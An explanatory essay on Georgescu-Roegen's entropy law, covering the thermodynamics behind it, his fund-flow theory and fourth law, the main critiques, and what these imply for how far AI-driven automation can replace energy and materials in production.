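# Georgescu-Roegen's Entropy Law and How Far AI Can Replace Physical Inputs

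## The laws of thermodynamics and the question about AI

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen (1906–1994), a Romanian-born mathematician and economist, argued that no technology can free an economy from its need for natural resources, because production irreversibly turns useful energy and concentrated materials into waste. He based this argument on the second law of thermodynamics, which he called the entropy law, and set it out at length in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Economists and physicists have disputed ever since whether he was right and, if he was, whether this makes any practical difference to growth. Forecasts that artificial intelligence will take over research and production again raise the question of how far better knowledge and cheap machine labour can replace energy, metal and land.

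Georgescu-Roegen came to economics through mathematics and statistics. According to Zamagni (2018), in *Georgescu-Roegen, Nicholas (1906–1994)*, he took a mathematics degree in Bucharest and a doctorate in statistics in Paris, then spent 1934 to 1936 at Harvard alongside the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He returned to Romania, fled in February 1948, and then taught at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee until he retired in 1976. Maneschi and Zamagni, in *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, 1906–1994*, divide his work into an early phase of pioneering mathematical economics and a later, long attempt to rebuild the theory of production around the entropy law. He had therefore helped to build the standard theory he later attacked. Ecological economists, who study the economy as a part of nature, count him among the founders of their field, although he turned down an advisory role at its new journal (Levallois,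 2010).

The forecasts about AI start from the fact that people can copy software. If a program can do a researcher's job, the research workforce can grow as fast as the supply of computer chips, without the years it takes to raise and educate people. More research gives better software, chips and robots, and robots can build the factories that make more robots. This process would end in full automation, where machines can do all the mental and physical work that production and research require. The bolder forecasters expect the world economy to grow by 30 per cent a year or more, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. Sceptics expect slow experiments, scarce materials or regulation to hold growth well below that. Over fifty years, growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies output about four times, while growth of 30 per cent multiplies it about half a million times, which raises the question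 of what all that output would be made of.

### Heat, work and the two laws

The first law of thermodynamics is that energy is neither created nor destroyed, so the total energy in a system cut off from its surroundings stays the same. Lozada (2004), in *Entropy and the Economic Process*, gives the example of an ice cube on a hot pavement. If heat flowed out of the ice and into the summer air, the ice would get colder and the air warmer, but the total energy would not change. This never happens, so something other than the first law must determine the direction in which heat flows.

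Physicists use entropy to describe which way heat can flow unaided. When heat flows into a body gently, with no friction or similar losses, the body's entropy rises by the amount of heat divided by the body's absolute temperature. (Absolute temperature is measured in kelvins from absolute zero, and a warm room is at about 300 K.) The same heat therefore changes the entropy of a cold body more than that of a hot one. If 600 joules flow from a body at 600 K to one at 300 K, the hot body's entropy falls by 1 joule per kelvin and the cold body's rises by 2, so the total rises by 1. Heat flowing the other way would lower the total by 1, and nobody has ever seen that happen unaided. The general rule, called the second law or entropy law, is that the entropy of an isolated system never falls.

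A heat engine is a device that takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Car engines and steam power stations are heat engines. Suppose one takes 600 joules from a source at 600 K, in surroundings at 300 K. The source loses 1 joule per kelvin of entropy. The engine itself ends each cycle as it began, and work carries no entropy away, so the cold surroundings must gain at least 1 joule per kelvin to make up the loss. At 300 K, that takes at least 300 joules of heat. By the first law, at most 300 joules remain to come out as work. The engine can turn at most half its heat into work, and the same reasoning gives the general rule:

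maximum share of heat turned into work = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

This is the Carnot limit, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who founded the subject in 1824. The University of Waterloo's course notes, *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, list its values for surroundings at 300 K: 25 per cent for a source at 400 K, 50 per cent at 600 K and 70 per cent at 1,000 K. The limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on the engine's design, materials or inventor, so Lozada treats it as a boundary that technical progress will never cross. But it applies only to heat engines, and engineers can sometimes avoid it by using a different kind of device, such as a fuel cell, which makes electricity from fuel by a chemical reaction.

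Available energy, which engineers also call exergy, is the part of an energy flow that can do work in a given environment. Every real process destroys some of it. In surroundings at 300 K, 600 joules of heat hold 300 joules of available energy if the heat is at 600 K, but none if it is at 300 K. Suppose friction and leaks limit a real engine to 200 joules of work from 600 joules of heat at 600 K. The engine sends the other 400 joules to the surroundings, whose entropy rises by 1⅓ joules per kelvin, while the source loses only 1 joule per kelvin. The engine has therefore created ⅓ of a joule per kelvin of entropy. Multiplying that by the temperature of the surroundings, 300 K, gives 100 joules, which is the difference between the 300 joules of work that were possible and the 200 obtained. The same calculation works for any process, so the entropy created is a direct measure of the available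 energy lost. These losses are large in practice. According to the University of Waterloo, most real heat engines are less than 40 per cent efficient, about half of what the ideal cycle would give.

When people say an economy "uses up" energy, they mean available energy. All of the energy still exists, mostly as lukewarm heat. Lozada points out that recycling it would use up more available energy than it recovered.

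### Where the Earth stands

The second law is stated for isolated systems, so the definition of "isolated" matters. The Physical Environment's *Earth System* defines an isolated system as one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, a closed system as one that exchanges energy but no matter, and an open system as one that exchanges both. A good thermos flask is nearly isolated, a sealed jar on a sunny windowsill is closed, and a pan of boiling water is open. Writers on entropy use these words carelessly, so a reader who sees "closed" in an argument about the economy should check whether the writer means closed or isolated.

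The Earth is very nearly a closed system. NASA's *Systems Thinking About the Earth System* describes a planet that takes in energy from the Sun and sends a roughly equal amount back to space as heat and light, while hardly any matter crosses the boundary, apart from some meteors and a few atoms, mostly hydrogen, at the top of the atmosphere. Sunlight is useful despite this balance because it comes from a surface at nearly 6,000 K, while the Earth sheds heat at well under 300 K, so more of the incoming energy than the outgoing energy is available to do work.

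Entropy on Earth can therefore fall, so long as it rises by at least as much somewhere else. A farm's soil, for example, can return to the same fertile state year after year without breaking the second law, because the farm is not isolated from the Sun. One has to apply the law to the farm and the Sun together, as Lozada does, and the Sun's entropy rises by more than the soil's falls. The second law alone therefore doesn't imply that the Earth must run down while the Sun shines. It does imply a difference between energy and materials. Sunlight arrives every day, at a rate nobody can raise. Hardly any copper arrives, and the copper already here stays but ends up scattered through landfill, soil and sea. How much of it people could recover, given enough sunlight, is among the most disputed points in the debate over Georgescu-Roegen.

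### Entropy and disorder

Many popular accounts define entropy as disorder, as do many teaching notes, including those from Waterloo, but the definition is misleading. Styer (2019), in *Entropy as Disorder*, gives the example of a bottle of Italian salad dressing, which reaches its highest entropy after it has stood for a while and separated neatly into oil on top and vinegar underneath. Similarly, when crushed ice melts in a bowl, the jagged heap becomes smooth, even water, which has higher entropy.

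Styer also tested the idea on people, using two pictures in which a computer had scattered 169 squares at random over a grid of 1,225 sites. In the first, the only rule was that no two squares could share a site, and the result looks clumpy and full of holes. The second, which also barred squares from adjacent sites, looks smooth and featureless. Styer asked hundreds of people, including physicists, which picture was typical of higher entropy, and most wrongly picked the smooth one. The extra rule lowers the entropy because it allows fewer arrangements, and entropy increases with the logarithm of their number. In the later *Addendum to "Entropy as Disorder"* (2023), Styer suggests "freedom" as a better everyday word than "disorder", and gives the example of a club, whose members have more ways to behave when its rules are lax. The use of "disorder" goes back to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz,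 who in 1882 applied it to gases under no outside force, where it fits.

Low entropy does not measure economic usefulness, though the word "disorder" can suggest that it does. *The Hotelling Rule for Entropy-Constrained Economic Growth* (Lozada, 2016) gives the example of slag and matte, the waste and the metal-bearing melt in a smelter. They separate spontaneously, which raises entropy, yet the result is tidier and worth more. Heating water in a kettle also raises the water's entropy and makes it more useful. The second law holds for the fuel, ore, products, fumes and heat taken together, but it does not determine the value of any one of them.

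### Three terms from economics

A production function gives the output a producer can get from given amounts of inputs. Lozada's example is corn grown from water and fertiliser. With one set of illustrative numbers, 1 per cent more water raises the harvest by about 0.2 per cent, though on another farm it might raise it by 0.8 per cent. For whole economies, the usual inputs are labour and capital (machines and buildings), and sometimes natural resources. Leaving resources out is convenient, but it assumes that output doesn't depend on them, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves nothing to make the machines from, which Lozada treats as a violation of the conservation of matter. Georgescu-Roegen had much the same complaint. As Maneschi (2000) puts it in *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and the Filiation of Economic Ideas*, standard theory ignores both the low-entropy resources that an economy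 absorbs and the high-entropy waste it turns them into.

Resource productivity is output divided by the natural resources used to make it. A car that goes 20 kilometres on a litre of petrol has twice the resource productivity of one that goes 10. Better technology often raises resource productivity, and the open question is how far it can rise.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, judged by how strongly producers shift between them when their relative price changes. In a bakery, a careful baker spills less flour and burns fewer loaves, so extra labour does replace a little flour. Once the waste is gone, another ten bakers add nothing. The elasticity here is far below one. Whenever it is below one, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck, and output approaches a ceiling however much of the other input is added. Above one, producers can manage without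 the scarce input altogether. The borderline is an elasticity of exactly one, which the formula behind the corn example assumes. Taken literally, that formula implies that a farmer with a tiny amount of water could grow any harvest given enough fertiliser, which no farmer believes. Economists use it because it is simple and works well enough within the range of ordinary farming. Much of the dispute over growth and resources is about what happens outside the range that anyone has observed.

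Automation through AI could provide an enormous supply of skilled labour, and perhaps of machines too. The value of that supply depends on how well labour and machines can replace energy and materials, and on how far AI can raise resource productivity.

### Three separate questions

The question of whether the entropy law limits growth contains three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

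**Is there a limit on physical output?** The laws of thermodynamics apply directly to physical output, such as tonnes of steel, loaves of bread and kilometres of travel. Steel, for example, has mass, and smelting it takes available energy. Lozada concludes that production will always need fresh inputs from nature, and that nature's stocks and the rate at which sunlight arrives are both finite. This is a strong reason to expect a limit on physical output, but it doesn't establish how much input each tonne needs, and therefore how high the limit is.

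**Is there a limit on economic value?** National income adds up what people pay for things, corrected for inflation, rather than the amount of material in them. Lozada mentions a personal computer made in 1987 that was valuable then and is junk now, even if it has not physically changed. If value can fall with no physical change, it can presumably rise without a matching rise in materials, as it does when somebody writes a better program for the same machine. Thermodynamics alone cannot settle whether value can keep rising forever on a fixed flow of energy and materials.

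**Is either limit near enough to matter for AI-driven growth?** A real limit matters to an economy only if it is what economists call "binding", meaning that it changes what people can do. The most remote limit is the solar system's heat death, the state of maximum entropy in which no further large-scale process can happen. Lozada's 2016 paper models an economy that might bring heat death forward, and finds the problem valid in theory but the constraint probably not binding in practice. Nearer limits, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth or the heat that industry gives off, could bind much sooner. How soon depends heavily on the growth rate. If the limit were a thousand times today's output, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would reach it in about 234 years, and one growing at 30 per cent would reach it in about 26.

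## Georgescu-Roegen's argument that production is irreversible

The founders of modern economics modelled their subject on mechanics, the science of moving bodies. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), Georgescu-Roegen complained that their successors had never noticed that this left out irreversible change. In mechanics, things only change place and can always move back, so a film of two billiard balls colliding makes sense in either direction. Textbooks likewise drew the economy as a circle between production and consumption, with nothing coming in from nature and nothing going out as waste. He suspected that this picture suited business people because money, unlike coal, does circulate.

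He argued from accepted physics and from a theory of what production consists of, without measurements of his own. "Low entropy" was his shorthand for energy that can still do work and for matter concentrated enough to use. The argument is spread over the 1971 book and an article, "Energy and Economic Myths" (1975), and one can set it out in five steps:

1. Production turns low entropy into high entropy. This is physics.
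2. People can use a given amount of low entropy only once. This is physics too, although his inference that scarcity comes from it is economics.
3. The stock of low entropy that people can get at on Earth is finite. Physics establishes that there is a limit, but any figure for the size of the stock involves a forecast about technology.
4. Workers and machines transform materials and energy, and cannot stand in for them. This is economics, with the conservation of matter behind it.
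5. Technology can therefore get more out of each unit of resources only up to a limit, which it may approach but not pass. For one well-defined task, such as turning heat into work, this is physics. For everything that people might ever make, it is a forecast.

### Why coal burns only once

Georgescu-Roegen used the example of a steam locomotive. Burning coal heats the boiler, the steam drives the train to the next station, and the heat ends up in the air. The total amount of matter and energy is the same as before, but the coal is now ash, which cannot heat a boiler. He concluded that the change must be qualitative. The energy in the coal was "free", his word for available, and has become "bound".

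Georgescu-Roegen granted that a steelworks lowers entropy locally when it makes steel from iron ore and coal, but the process raises entropy by more elsewhere. Even if the coal were left in the seam, its energy would eventually degrade.

Georgescu-Roegen inferred that scarcity depends on this one-way change. If people could burn the same lump of coal again and again, he wrote, scarcity would hardly exist, and a growing population could, up to a point, use the existing stocks more often. This is a bold claim, because many things are scarce for other reasons. Time, for example, would still be scarce if coal could be reused.

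Georgescu-Roegen used the term "bootlegging" low entropy for the recurrent hope that some ingenious device will get round the entropy law. He included the idea of pollution-free industry, at least where its supporters thought it would cost nothing. He argued that a steelworks produces waste as surely as it produces steel, and that cleaning up the waste uses more low entropy.

Georgescu-Roegen also insisted that the change can never be reversed, even in principle. Since Ludwig Boltzmann in the nineteenth century, physicists have explained the entropy law by probability. On their account, a pile of ash could in principle become able to heat the boiler again, but the chance is too small for anyone ever to see it happen. Georgescu-Roegen thought this explanation was a way to protect mechanics from contrary evidence. Levallois found a folder in Georgescu-Roegen's papers of clippings that show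 absurdly unlikely scenes, one with the caption "In the long run, it has to happen!" The economic argument doesn't need his stricter claim, because a chance that small is of no practical use for running a boiler.

### What people can reach

Georgescu-Roegen divided humanity's "dowry" into the stock of low entropy on and inside the Earth and the flow of sunlight. He estimated that the whole stock of natural resources is equivalent to no more than a few days of sunlight. Yet he thought that the stock would determine how long the human species lasts, barring some other catastrophe, because humans now depend on their tools as they depend on their lungs, and sunlight does not supply the iron that tools require. He took the point about tools from the biologist Alfred Lotka, who distinguished the organs that animals are born with from the knives, boats and engines that humans make for themselves.

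In the 1975 article, which Couix (2019) examines in *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*, Georgescu-Roegen distinguished available energy from accessible energy. The energy in an oil deposit is accessible only if extracting, moving and refining the oil takes less energy than the oil contains. Suppose a deposit holds 100 units of energy. If bringing the oil into use takes 20 units, the deposit is accessible and leaves a gain of 80. If it takes 120, the energy is still available in the physicist's sense, but the deposit is useless as an energy source whatever the price of oil.

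The accessible stock therefore depends on what people know how to do. A drilling method that cut the energy needed for extraction from 120 units to 60 would make the useless deposit worth exploiting, and AI that sped up research might find many such methods. No method could get more than 100 units out of the deposit. Technology could therefore enlarge the accessible stock a good deal within a finite total, but Georgescu-Roegen's argument doesn't determine by how much.

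Georgescu-Roegen then asked how people should use the stock. Estimates at the time of the largest population the Earth could support ranged from 5 billion to 45 billion. He thought these estimates addressed the wrong question because they left out how long the Earth could support that many people. He proposed counting the "quantity of life", the total years lived by all present and future people. If the stock could support 45 billion people for a thousand years, the total would be 45 trillion years of life. With the same use per person, it could support 4.5 billion people for ten thousand years, which gives the same total, and the total rises only if each person uses less.

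This reasoning underlies his most famous example. He wrote in the book's introduction that the best use of iron is to make ploughs and harrows as people need them, not Rolls-Royces or even tractors. In a more often quoted version, he argued that making a Cadillac uses up low entropy that could have gone into a plough or a spade, and so reduces the number of people who can live in the future.

The only physics in the example is that the energy spent on making the car can't be used again. The claim that people in the distant future will run short of iron for ploughs, and will have found nothing to replace it, is a forecast. Georgescu-Roegen presented the population problem as "stripped of all value considerations", but the aim of maximising years lived is a value judgement. It gives a year of life in ten thousand years' time the same weight as one today, and ignores how good either year is.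 He admitted that the line between vital and non-vital needs is blurred, but he was sure that a Rolls-Royce was not a vital need.

Georgescu-Roegen expected that people might one day find it worthwhile to return to draught animals, whose energy comes from sunlight, and that they would have to make motor fuel from corn. He could not say when, because the entropy law determines the direction of change but not its speed or route. His historical parallel was the Eurasian steppe, where he believed sheep had grazed for thousands of years before the soil gave out and its peoples had to migrate. Levallois concludes that nobody can tell from the argument whether the shortage will affect people now alive or some remote generation.

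### Funds and flows

A standard production function lists labour, machines and natural resources side by side, as if they all contributed to output in the same way. Georgescu-Roegen separated them into funds and flows. Funds are the workers, machines and land that carry out production. Flows are the materials and energy that they transform. In a bakery, the baker and the oven are funds, and they are much the same at the end of the day as they were in the morning. Flour and gas are flows, which baking turns into bread, crumbs and hot air.

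Funds and flows also differ in how fast people can use them. A bakery with enough ovens could use a month's flour in a day, but an oven with 10,000 hours of service left can provide at most 24 of them in a day. Maintaining the oven takes a further flow of parts and energy.

The distinction suggests a limit on substitution, because if funds act on flows, more funds cannot take the place of flows. In a 1979 attack on the growth models of Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, quoted by Couix, Georgescu-Roegen wrote that extra capital or labour can only reduce the waste in making a commodity. For example, once a bakery has stopped spilling flour and burning loaves, more bakers would not get more bread from the same flour.

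Couix points out that this holds only for material inputs, and only while the product stays the same. A better-designed bridge, for example, can carry the same traffic with less steel, and the saving doesn't come from wasting less steel on the old design. Georgescu-Roegen granted that a new design may provide the same service with less matter or energy, but he replied that these savings must also have a limit. His argument then depends mainly on that limit rather than on the nature of funds and flows.

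In these terms, a robot is a fund, like the worker it replaces, and so is a computer running an AI system. Full automation would make funds very plentiful, but production would still need physical inputs to transform. Automation could reduce the amount needed for each service only by cutting waste or finding better designs.

### Where the limit lies

Couix reports that the limit on technology first appears in the 1975 article, in the discussion of accessible energy, and not in the 1971 book. Georgescu-Roegen wrote that the efficiency of extracting energy depends on the technology of the day, but that each situation also has a theoretical limit which no technology can reach, "as we know from Carnot".

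Georgescu-Roegen used "efficiency" to mean the energy obtained divided by the energy spent, which is 5 for a deposit that yields 100 units and takes 20 units to extract. Carnot's limit applies to a different ratio, the share of heat that an engine can turn into work, which is always below 1. Later in the same article, Georgescu-Roegen extended the idea from energy extraction to technology in general. He argued that continual progress does not imply progress beyond every limit, since a sequence of numbers can rise forever and still have a ceiling. This is mathematically correct, as the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on always increases but never reaches 1, but it shows only that technology *could* behave this way. To claim that it does, he relied on the "theoretical coefficient of efficiency", which Carnot worked out for heat engines, not for the production of goods and services in general.

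By 1979, Georgescu-Roegen was applying the limit to matter as well as energy. He wrote that denying it would mean believing that the economy is headed for "an earthly Garden of Eden". According to Couix, his later writings do not mention the limit.

If the accessible stock of an essential resource is 1,000 tonnes and no technology will ever get more than 10 units of output from a tonne, people can produce at most 10,000 units in total. No constant level of output, however low, can then continue forever. Solow accepted this inference, but his models avoid the conclusion by assuming that output per tonne has no upper limit. Couix sees the existence of such a limit as the real logical foundation of Georgescu-Roegen's case against those models.

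An obvious way out is sunlight. An economy that got all its energy from the Sun would not be running down a stock of fuel, and a ceiling on efficiency would then restrict how much it could produce each year without restricting how long it could last. Georgescu-Roegen blocked this way out with a claim about matter. He had always thought that materials degrade as energy does, and he came to believe that physicists had overlooked the fact and that it deserved to be a fourth law of thermodynamics. (The third law says, roughly, that nothing can be cooled all the way to absolute zero.)

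According to his fourth law, a closed system, which the Earth very nearly is, cannot do work at a constant rate forever, because its usable matter keeps dispersing and no amount of energy would make complete recycling possible. Tyres, for example, wear into dust along thousands of kilometres of road, and coins lose a little metal as they are handled. If the law is true, an economy on Earth must eventually decline however much sunlight it captures. He presented the law as physics, and it became one of his most controversial claims. Critics object that with enough energy people could in principle recover any dispersed material.

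### Poisonous mushrooms and the enjoyment of life

Georgescu-Roegen thought that low entropy was necessary for a thing to have economic value but not sufficient, so entropy could not measure that value. People struggle for low entropy, he wrote, but not for just any form of it. Nobody can use the low entropy in a poisonous mushroom, and not everybody wants the low entropy in seaweed or beetles. He accepted that it could be useful for an engineer to compare two processes by how much entropy they create, but he denied that a system of equations that reduced everything to entropy could explain what people want.

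His second qualification is that the true product of the economy is an immaterial flux he called "the enjoyment of life." In purely physical terms, an economy turns resources into waste, its only material end product, and he thought it absurd to suppose that people work to produce waste. More consumption tends to increase the enjoyment of life, and the drudgery of work reduces it. By this account, machines that took over dull work would add to the economy's true product even if they produced no more goods.

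This qualification opens a gap in the argument, which a simple identity makes visible:

enjoyment = resources used × physical output per unit of resources × enjoyment per unit of physical output

The finite stock limits the first term over all future time, and the supposed ceiling on technology limits the second. The entropy law does not limit the third. Enjoyment has no physical unit, and Georgescu-Roegen named no maximum for how much of it a kilogram or a joule can support. For example, a good cook can make a more enjoyable meal than a bad one from the same eggs and gas.

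Georgescu-Roegen could have answered, correctly, that only living people enjoy anything and that they need food, shelter and tools. Enjoyment therefore cannot continue if the flow of resources runs out, which is a reason to expect a limit on how many people can live and for how long. But to show a limit on how well they can live, or on the value of what they produce each year, he would have needed a further premise about human wants, which cannot be derived from thermodynamics.

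### The quarrel with Daly

Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen's who did much to establish ecological economics as a field, accepted most of this argument but drew a different practical conclusion from it. He wanted a steady-state economy, with a constant population and a constant stock of goods, maintained with the smallest possible flow of resources. Couix describes this as their main disagreement.

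Georgescu-Roegen thought that the steady state was an illusion. Levallois quotes his 1975 verdict that in a finite environment growth, zero growth and even decline cannot last forever, unless the decline heads towards annihilation. The exception follows from arithmetic. If an economy uses 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 10,000 tonnes, the stock runs out in a century. Halving the rate adds another century, and a decline that levels off at 10 tonnes a year still eventually exhausts the stock.

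The stock lasts forever only if use keeps shrinking towards zero. If use starts at 100 tonnes a year and falls by 1 per cent every year, the total over all future time is 10,000 tonnes. After 500 years, annual use is about two-thirds of a tonne. If there is a limit to how much technology can produce from a tonne, output must also shrink towards zero.

Daly could accept all of this and still recommend the steady state as a way to keep the economy in decent condition for a long time, though not forever. On that reading, the two disagreed mostly about what to aim for. Georgescu-Roegen wanted growth to stop and then reverse, to save resources for later generations, and he had little patience with anyone who asked for less. He joined the Club of Rome, the international group that had commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report warning that continued growth could end in collapse. He soon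 resigned because, according to Levallois, the Club was moving towards "sustainable growth" while he believed decline was inescapable.

The disagreement was partly about physics. An economy that lives on a finite stock of resources will eventually use it up. But if sunlight supplied all the energy, and people used some of it to recover metals as fast as they scattered them, a steady state could in principle last about as long as the Sun kept the Earth habitable. Georgescu-Roegen could rule that out only if his fourth law was true.

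## What physics supports and rejects in the argument

Georgescu-Roegen made three claims that go beyond the accepted laws of thermodynamics and that physicists can check. He held that industry depends on a finite stock of low entropy in the Earth, that each use of this stock shortens humanity's future, and that matter wears out for good however much energy people have. Economists still build on his work, as Capoani, Shnaider and Griseri (2026) do in discussing resource scarcity and ecological constraints. All three claims are wrong or badly overstated as physics, but part of his argument doesn't depend on them.

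### The finite stock and the Sun

The usual objection to the finite stock argument is that the Earth is not isolated, because it keeps receiving sunlight. Some critics say that Georgescu-Roegen overlooked this and based his whole theory on an elementary mistake.

In *How the light gets in*, the ecological economist Tim Jackson (2018) replied that Georgescu-Roegen did not overlook sunlight, since the opening pages of his 1971 book count it as part of humanity's "dowry". Jackson drew on the book around 1990, when most people in Britain saw solar power as a concern for cranks, to propose a series of articles on renewable energy to the journal *Energy Policy*. He reads Georgescu-Roegen as wanting an economy that ran on renewable resources instead of fossil fuels.

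Jackson is right that Georgescu-Roegen knew about the Sun, but Georgescu-Roegen still calculated as if industry could not run on sunlight. In an essay that Lozada quotes, he divided the Earth's stock of low entropy by the amount people use each year, and called the result the number of years left to industrial civilisation. With a stock of 10,000 units and annual use of 10, industry would have 1,000 years. He thought it "beyond question" that industry would end long before the Sun did. That conclusion follows only if people cannot switch from the Earth's stock to the flow of sunlight.

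He doubted that they could for two reasons. Sunlight arrives thinly spread, "like a fine rain, almost a microscopic mist" (1975), so people need a lot of equipment to collect it. He also believed that solar cells took more energy to make than they would ever capture. The physicist Robert Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, rejects both reasons. Plants manage well on thin sunlight, and the claim about solar cells relied on an early prototype that was long out of date. People burn fossil fuels because they are cheap and easy to get, not because there is no alternative. Ayres put the available energy that drives the world economy at a little over 0.01 per cent of what the Sun delivers to the Earth's surface.

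Ayres did not think the switch to solar power would be simple. Solar cells take time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and estimates of that time leave out much of the supporting industry. Nobody could say how efficient an industry would be if it had to build all its own solar cells, mines and factories using only solar power. The answer depends on engineering and can't be derived from the entropy law.

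Ayres accepted part of the claim about the stock: people are using up fossil fuels far faster than nature made them. He thought this mattered because the chemical industry had no plausible substitute for them as a raw material. That overstates the problem, because chemists have known since about 1900 how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, so the main obstacle is the energy it takes.

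### How much entropy people produce

Kåberger and Månsson (2001), in *Entropy and economic processes*, compared the entropy people produce with the entropy the Earth would produce without them. Lozada reproduces their calculation, which divides a flow of heat by its temperature to find the entropy it carries.

The Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. (A terawatt is a trillion watts, and a petawatt, PW, is a thousand terawatts.) Dividing by the temperature of the Sun's surface, 5,760 K, gives an inflow of entropy of 0.03 PW/K. The Earth sends about the same amount of energy back to space, but at only 278 K, so the outflow of entropy is much larger:

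entropy produced on Earth = 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.6 PW/K

Nearly all of this comes from natural processes that turn sunlight into low-temperature heat. The calculation is rough because light carries somewhat more entropy than the simple rule gives. Lozada compares it with more careful estimates of 0.61 PW/K by Aoki (1983) and about 0.65 PW/K by Wu and Liu (2010).

Kåberger and Månsson took the world's commercial energy use to be 10 terawatts. If all of it ends up as heat at 278 K, it produces about 0.04 terawatts per kelvin of entropy. Natural entropy production is some 15,000 times larger. About half of the sunlight reaches the ground, and natural entropy production at the surface is still about 7,500 times the human contribution.

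Energy use has grown since then. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives a total supply of just over 600 exajoules for 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts. The same calculation now gives human entropy production of about 0.07 terawatts per kelvin. Natural entropy production is still about 9,000 times larger, or about 4,400 times larger counting only production at the surface.

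People could also produce a lot of entropy without adding much to the total. Sunlight that falls on bare rock turns straight into heat. If a solar panel covers the rock, part of the sunlight's energy can run a lathe before turning into heat. The entropy produced is nearly the same in both cases. Kåberger and Månsson describe this as replacing natural entropy production with society's.

People could not safely increase their energy use by the factor of 9,000, because waste heat would overheat the planet long before that. A process that produces a small share of the entropy can also have a large effect on nature. Burning fossil fuels adds almost nothing to the Earth's production of entropy, but the carbon dioxide it releases has changed the climate.

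### A budget that lasts until the heat death

Georgescu-Roegen's claim that every Cadillac built means fewer human lives in the future treats low entropy as a stock that people draw down, which isn't quite right because entropy is not a substance in the ground. Lozada worked out a physically correct version. The solar system will reach its heat death when everything in it has cooled to the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, now about 2.7 K. The difference between its entropy today and its entropy then is fixed, so it is a kind of budget. If the budget were 1,000 units and natural processes used 1 unit a year, heat death would come in 1,000 years. If human activity used another quarter of a unit a year, it would come in 800.

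Lozada imagines a planner who wants both a long time before heat death and a high level of wellbeing until then. More consumption raises wellbeing but may use up the budget faster. The economist Harold Hotelling solved a similar problem in 1931 for the owner of a mine, who can either sell a tonne of ore now and invest the profit or leave the ore in the ground. Owners will do some of each only if the profit on a tonne rises at the rate of interest. In Lozada's model, a different quantity rises steadily:

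extra wellbeing from a little more consumption ÷ extra entropy it produces

It rises at the planner's discount rate, the rate at which the planner reduces the weight of wellbeing in later years. With Lozada's example formulas, a discount rate of 3 per cent would make consumption fall by 2 per cent a year. Georgescu-Roegen disliked Hotelling's approach, partly because it discounts the future. But the model also works with a discount rate of zero, and consumption in the example then stays constant.

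The idea of an entropy budget is therefore coherent. Whether it matters depends on its "shadow value", which is how much better off people would be if the budget were slightly larger. One can also think of this as the tax on entropy that would make firms take the budget into account. Lozada concludes that the shadow value is probably indistinguishable from zero.

The main reason is that people produce very little entropy, even compared with the Earth's natural production, and the budget also covers the Sun. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so counting the whole Sun makes the human share roughly two billion times smaller. The Sun will also burn its fuel at the same rate whatever people do on Earth. If the Sun makes the solar system uninhabitable before the heat death, humanity will never reach the end of the budget, and the shadow value will be exactly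 zero. Lozada also leaves open the possibility that some human activity slows the rise in entropy.

A budget for the Earth alone would run out much sooner, but Lozada objects that such a budget assumes from the start that industry can't run on sunlight. Georgescu-Roegen believed this, though no law of physics prevents industry from running on sunlight.

### Whether matter wears out for good

Georgescu-Roegen's fourth law would rule out an economy that ran on sunlight and reused its metals forever. The engineer Geoffrey Hammond and the economist Adrian Winnett reject it as "dubious physics" in *The Influence of Thermodynamic Ideas on Ecological Economics* (2009). They point out that the standard formula for available energy already includes a term for how concentrated each substance is. A lump of copper has more available energy than the same copper scattered through rock, and energy from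 elsewhere can make up the difference. They also argue that materials scatter in production mainly because machining leaves scrap, which people can collect. This argument is less convincing because it doesn't cover tyre dust or the metal that rubs off coins.

Bianciardi, Tiezzi and Ulgiati objected in 1993 that people could in principle recycle matter completely if they had enough available energy. Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, agreed that the second law sets no limit on recycling, but found that a stable system needs an outside supply of available energy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material.

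Suppose people keep 100 tonnes of a metal in use, lose 1 per cent of it a year, and can recover 0.1 per cent of the scattered metal a year. At first they recover almost nothing and have to mine metal to replace their losses. Once the scattered stockpile reaches 1,000 tonnes, they recover 1 tonne a year, which replaces the 1 tonne they lose, and they can continue indefinitely without mining. This requires 1,100 tonnes in total. If the Earth had only 550 tonnes, they could keep 50 in use. The total therefore limits how much metal people can use at once, but not how long they can use it.

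Ayres's *Industrial Metabolism* (1989) describes the biosphere as very nearly a perfect recycling system, though it was not one when life began, and compares modern industry to that earliest stage. Sunlight drives the circulation of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Phosphorus is an exception. Ayres later noted that phosphate fertiliser soon gets trapped in insoluble compounds in the soil, and that no other element can replace phosphorus in living things. He thought there was probably enough phosphate ore for a couple of hundred years and hoped that engineered microbes might one day free the trapped phosphorus.

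Wear on recycling machines would support the fourth law only if the machines lost at least as much metal as they recovered. Suppose that recovering 100 kilograms of copper wears 1 kilogram off the machines. Recovering that kilogram wears off another 10 grams, and so on, but the total to be recovered is only about 101 kilograms. Losses may be large enough for some rare metals with some methods, but no law of nature makes them so in every case.

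Romeiro and Sá Earp (2013), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, defend the opposite view with a mathematical proof. They argue that if all the matter and energy in an economy one year were still there the next, the economy would be a perpetual motion machine, so some must always escape as waste. The proof treats matter and energy as a single quantity and assumes no outside source of low entropy. The water cycle has such a source in fresh sunlight, so the same water can evaporate and fall as rain for billions of years without the cycle being a perpetual motion machine. Romeiro and Sá Earp also warn that people may discover how much waste an ecosystem can absorb only after they have exceeded the limit, which is a real danger whether or not perfect recycling is possible.

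### The least energy needed to recover copper

Chemists use the entropy law to calculate exact quantities, although Georgescu-Roegen insisted that it was a qualitative statement. Lozada, for example, calculates that a hypothetical reaction between two gases would stop when 47.7 per cent complete. The same methods give the minimum available energy needed to separate a mixture.

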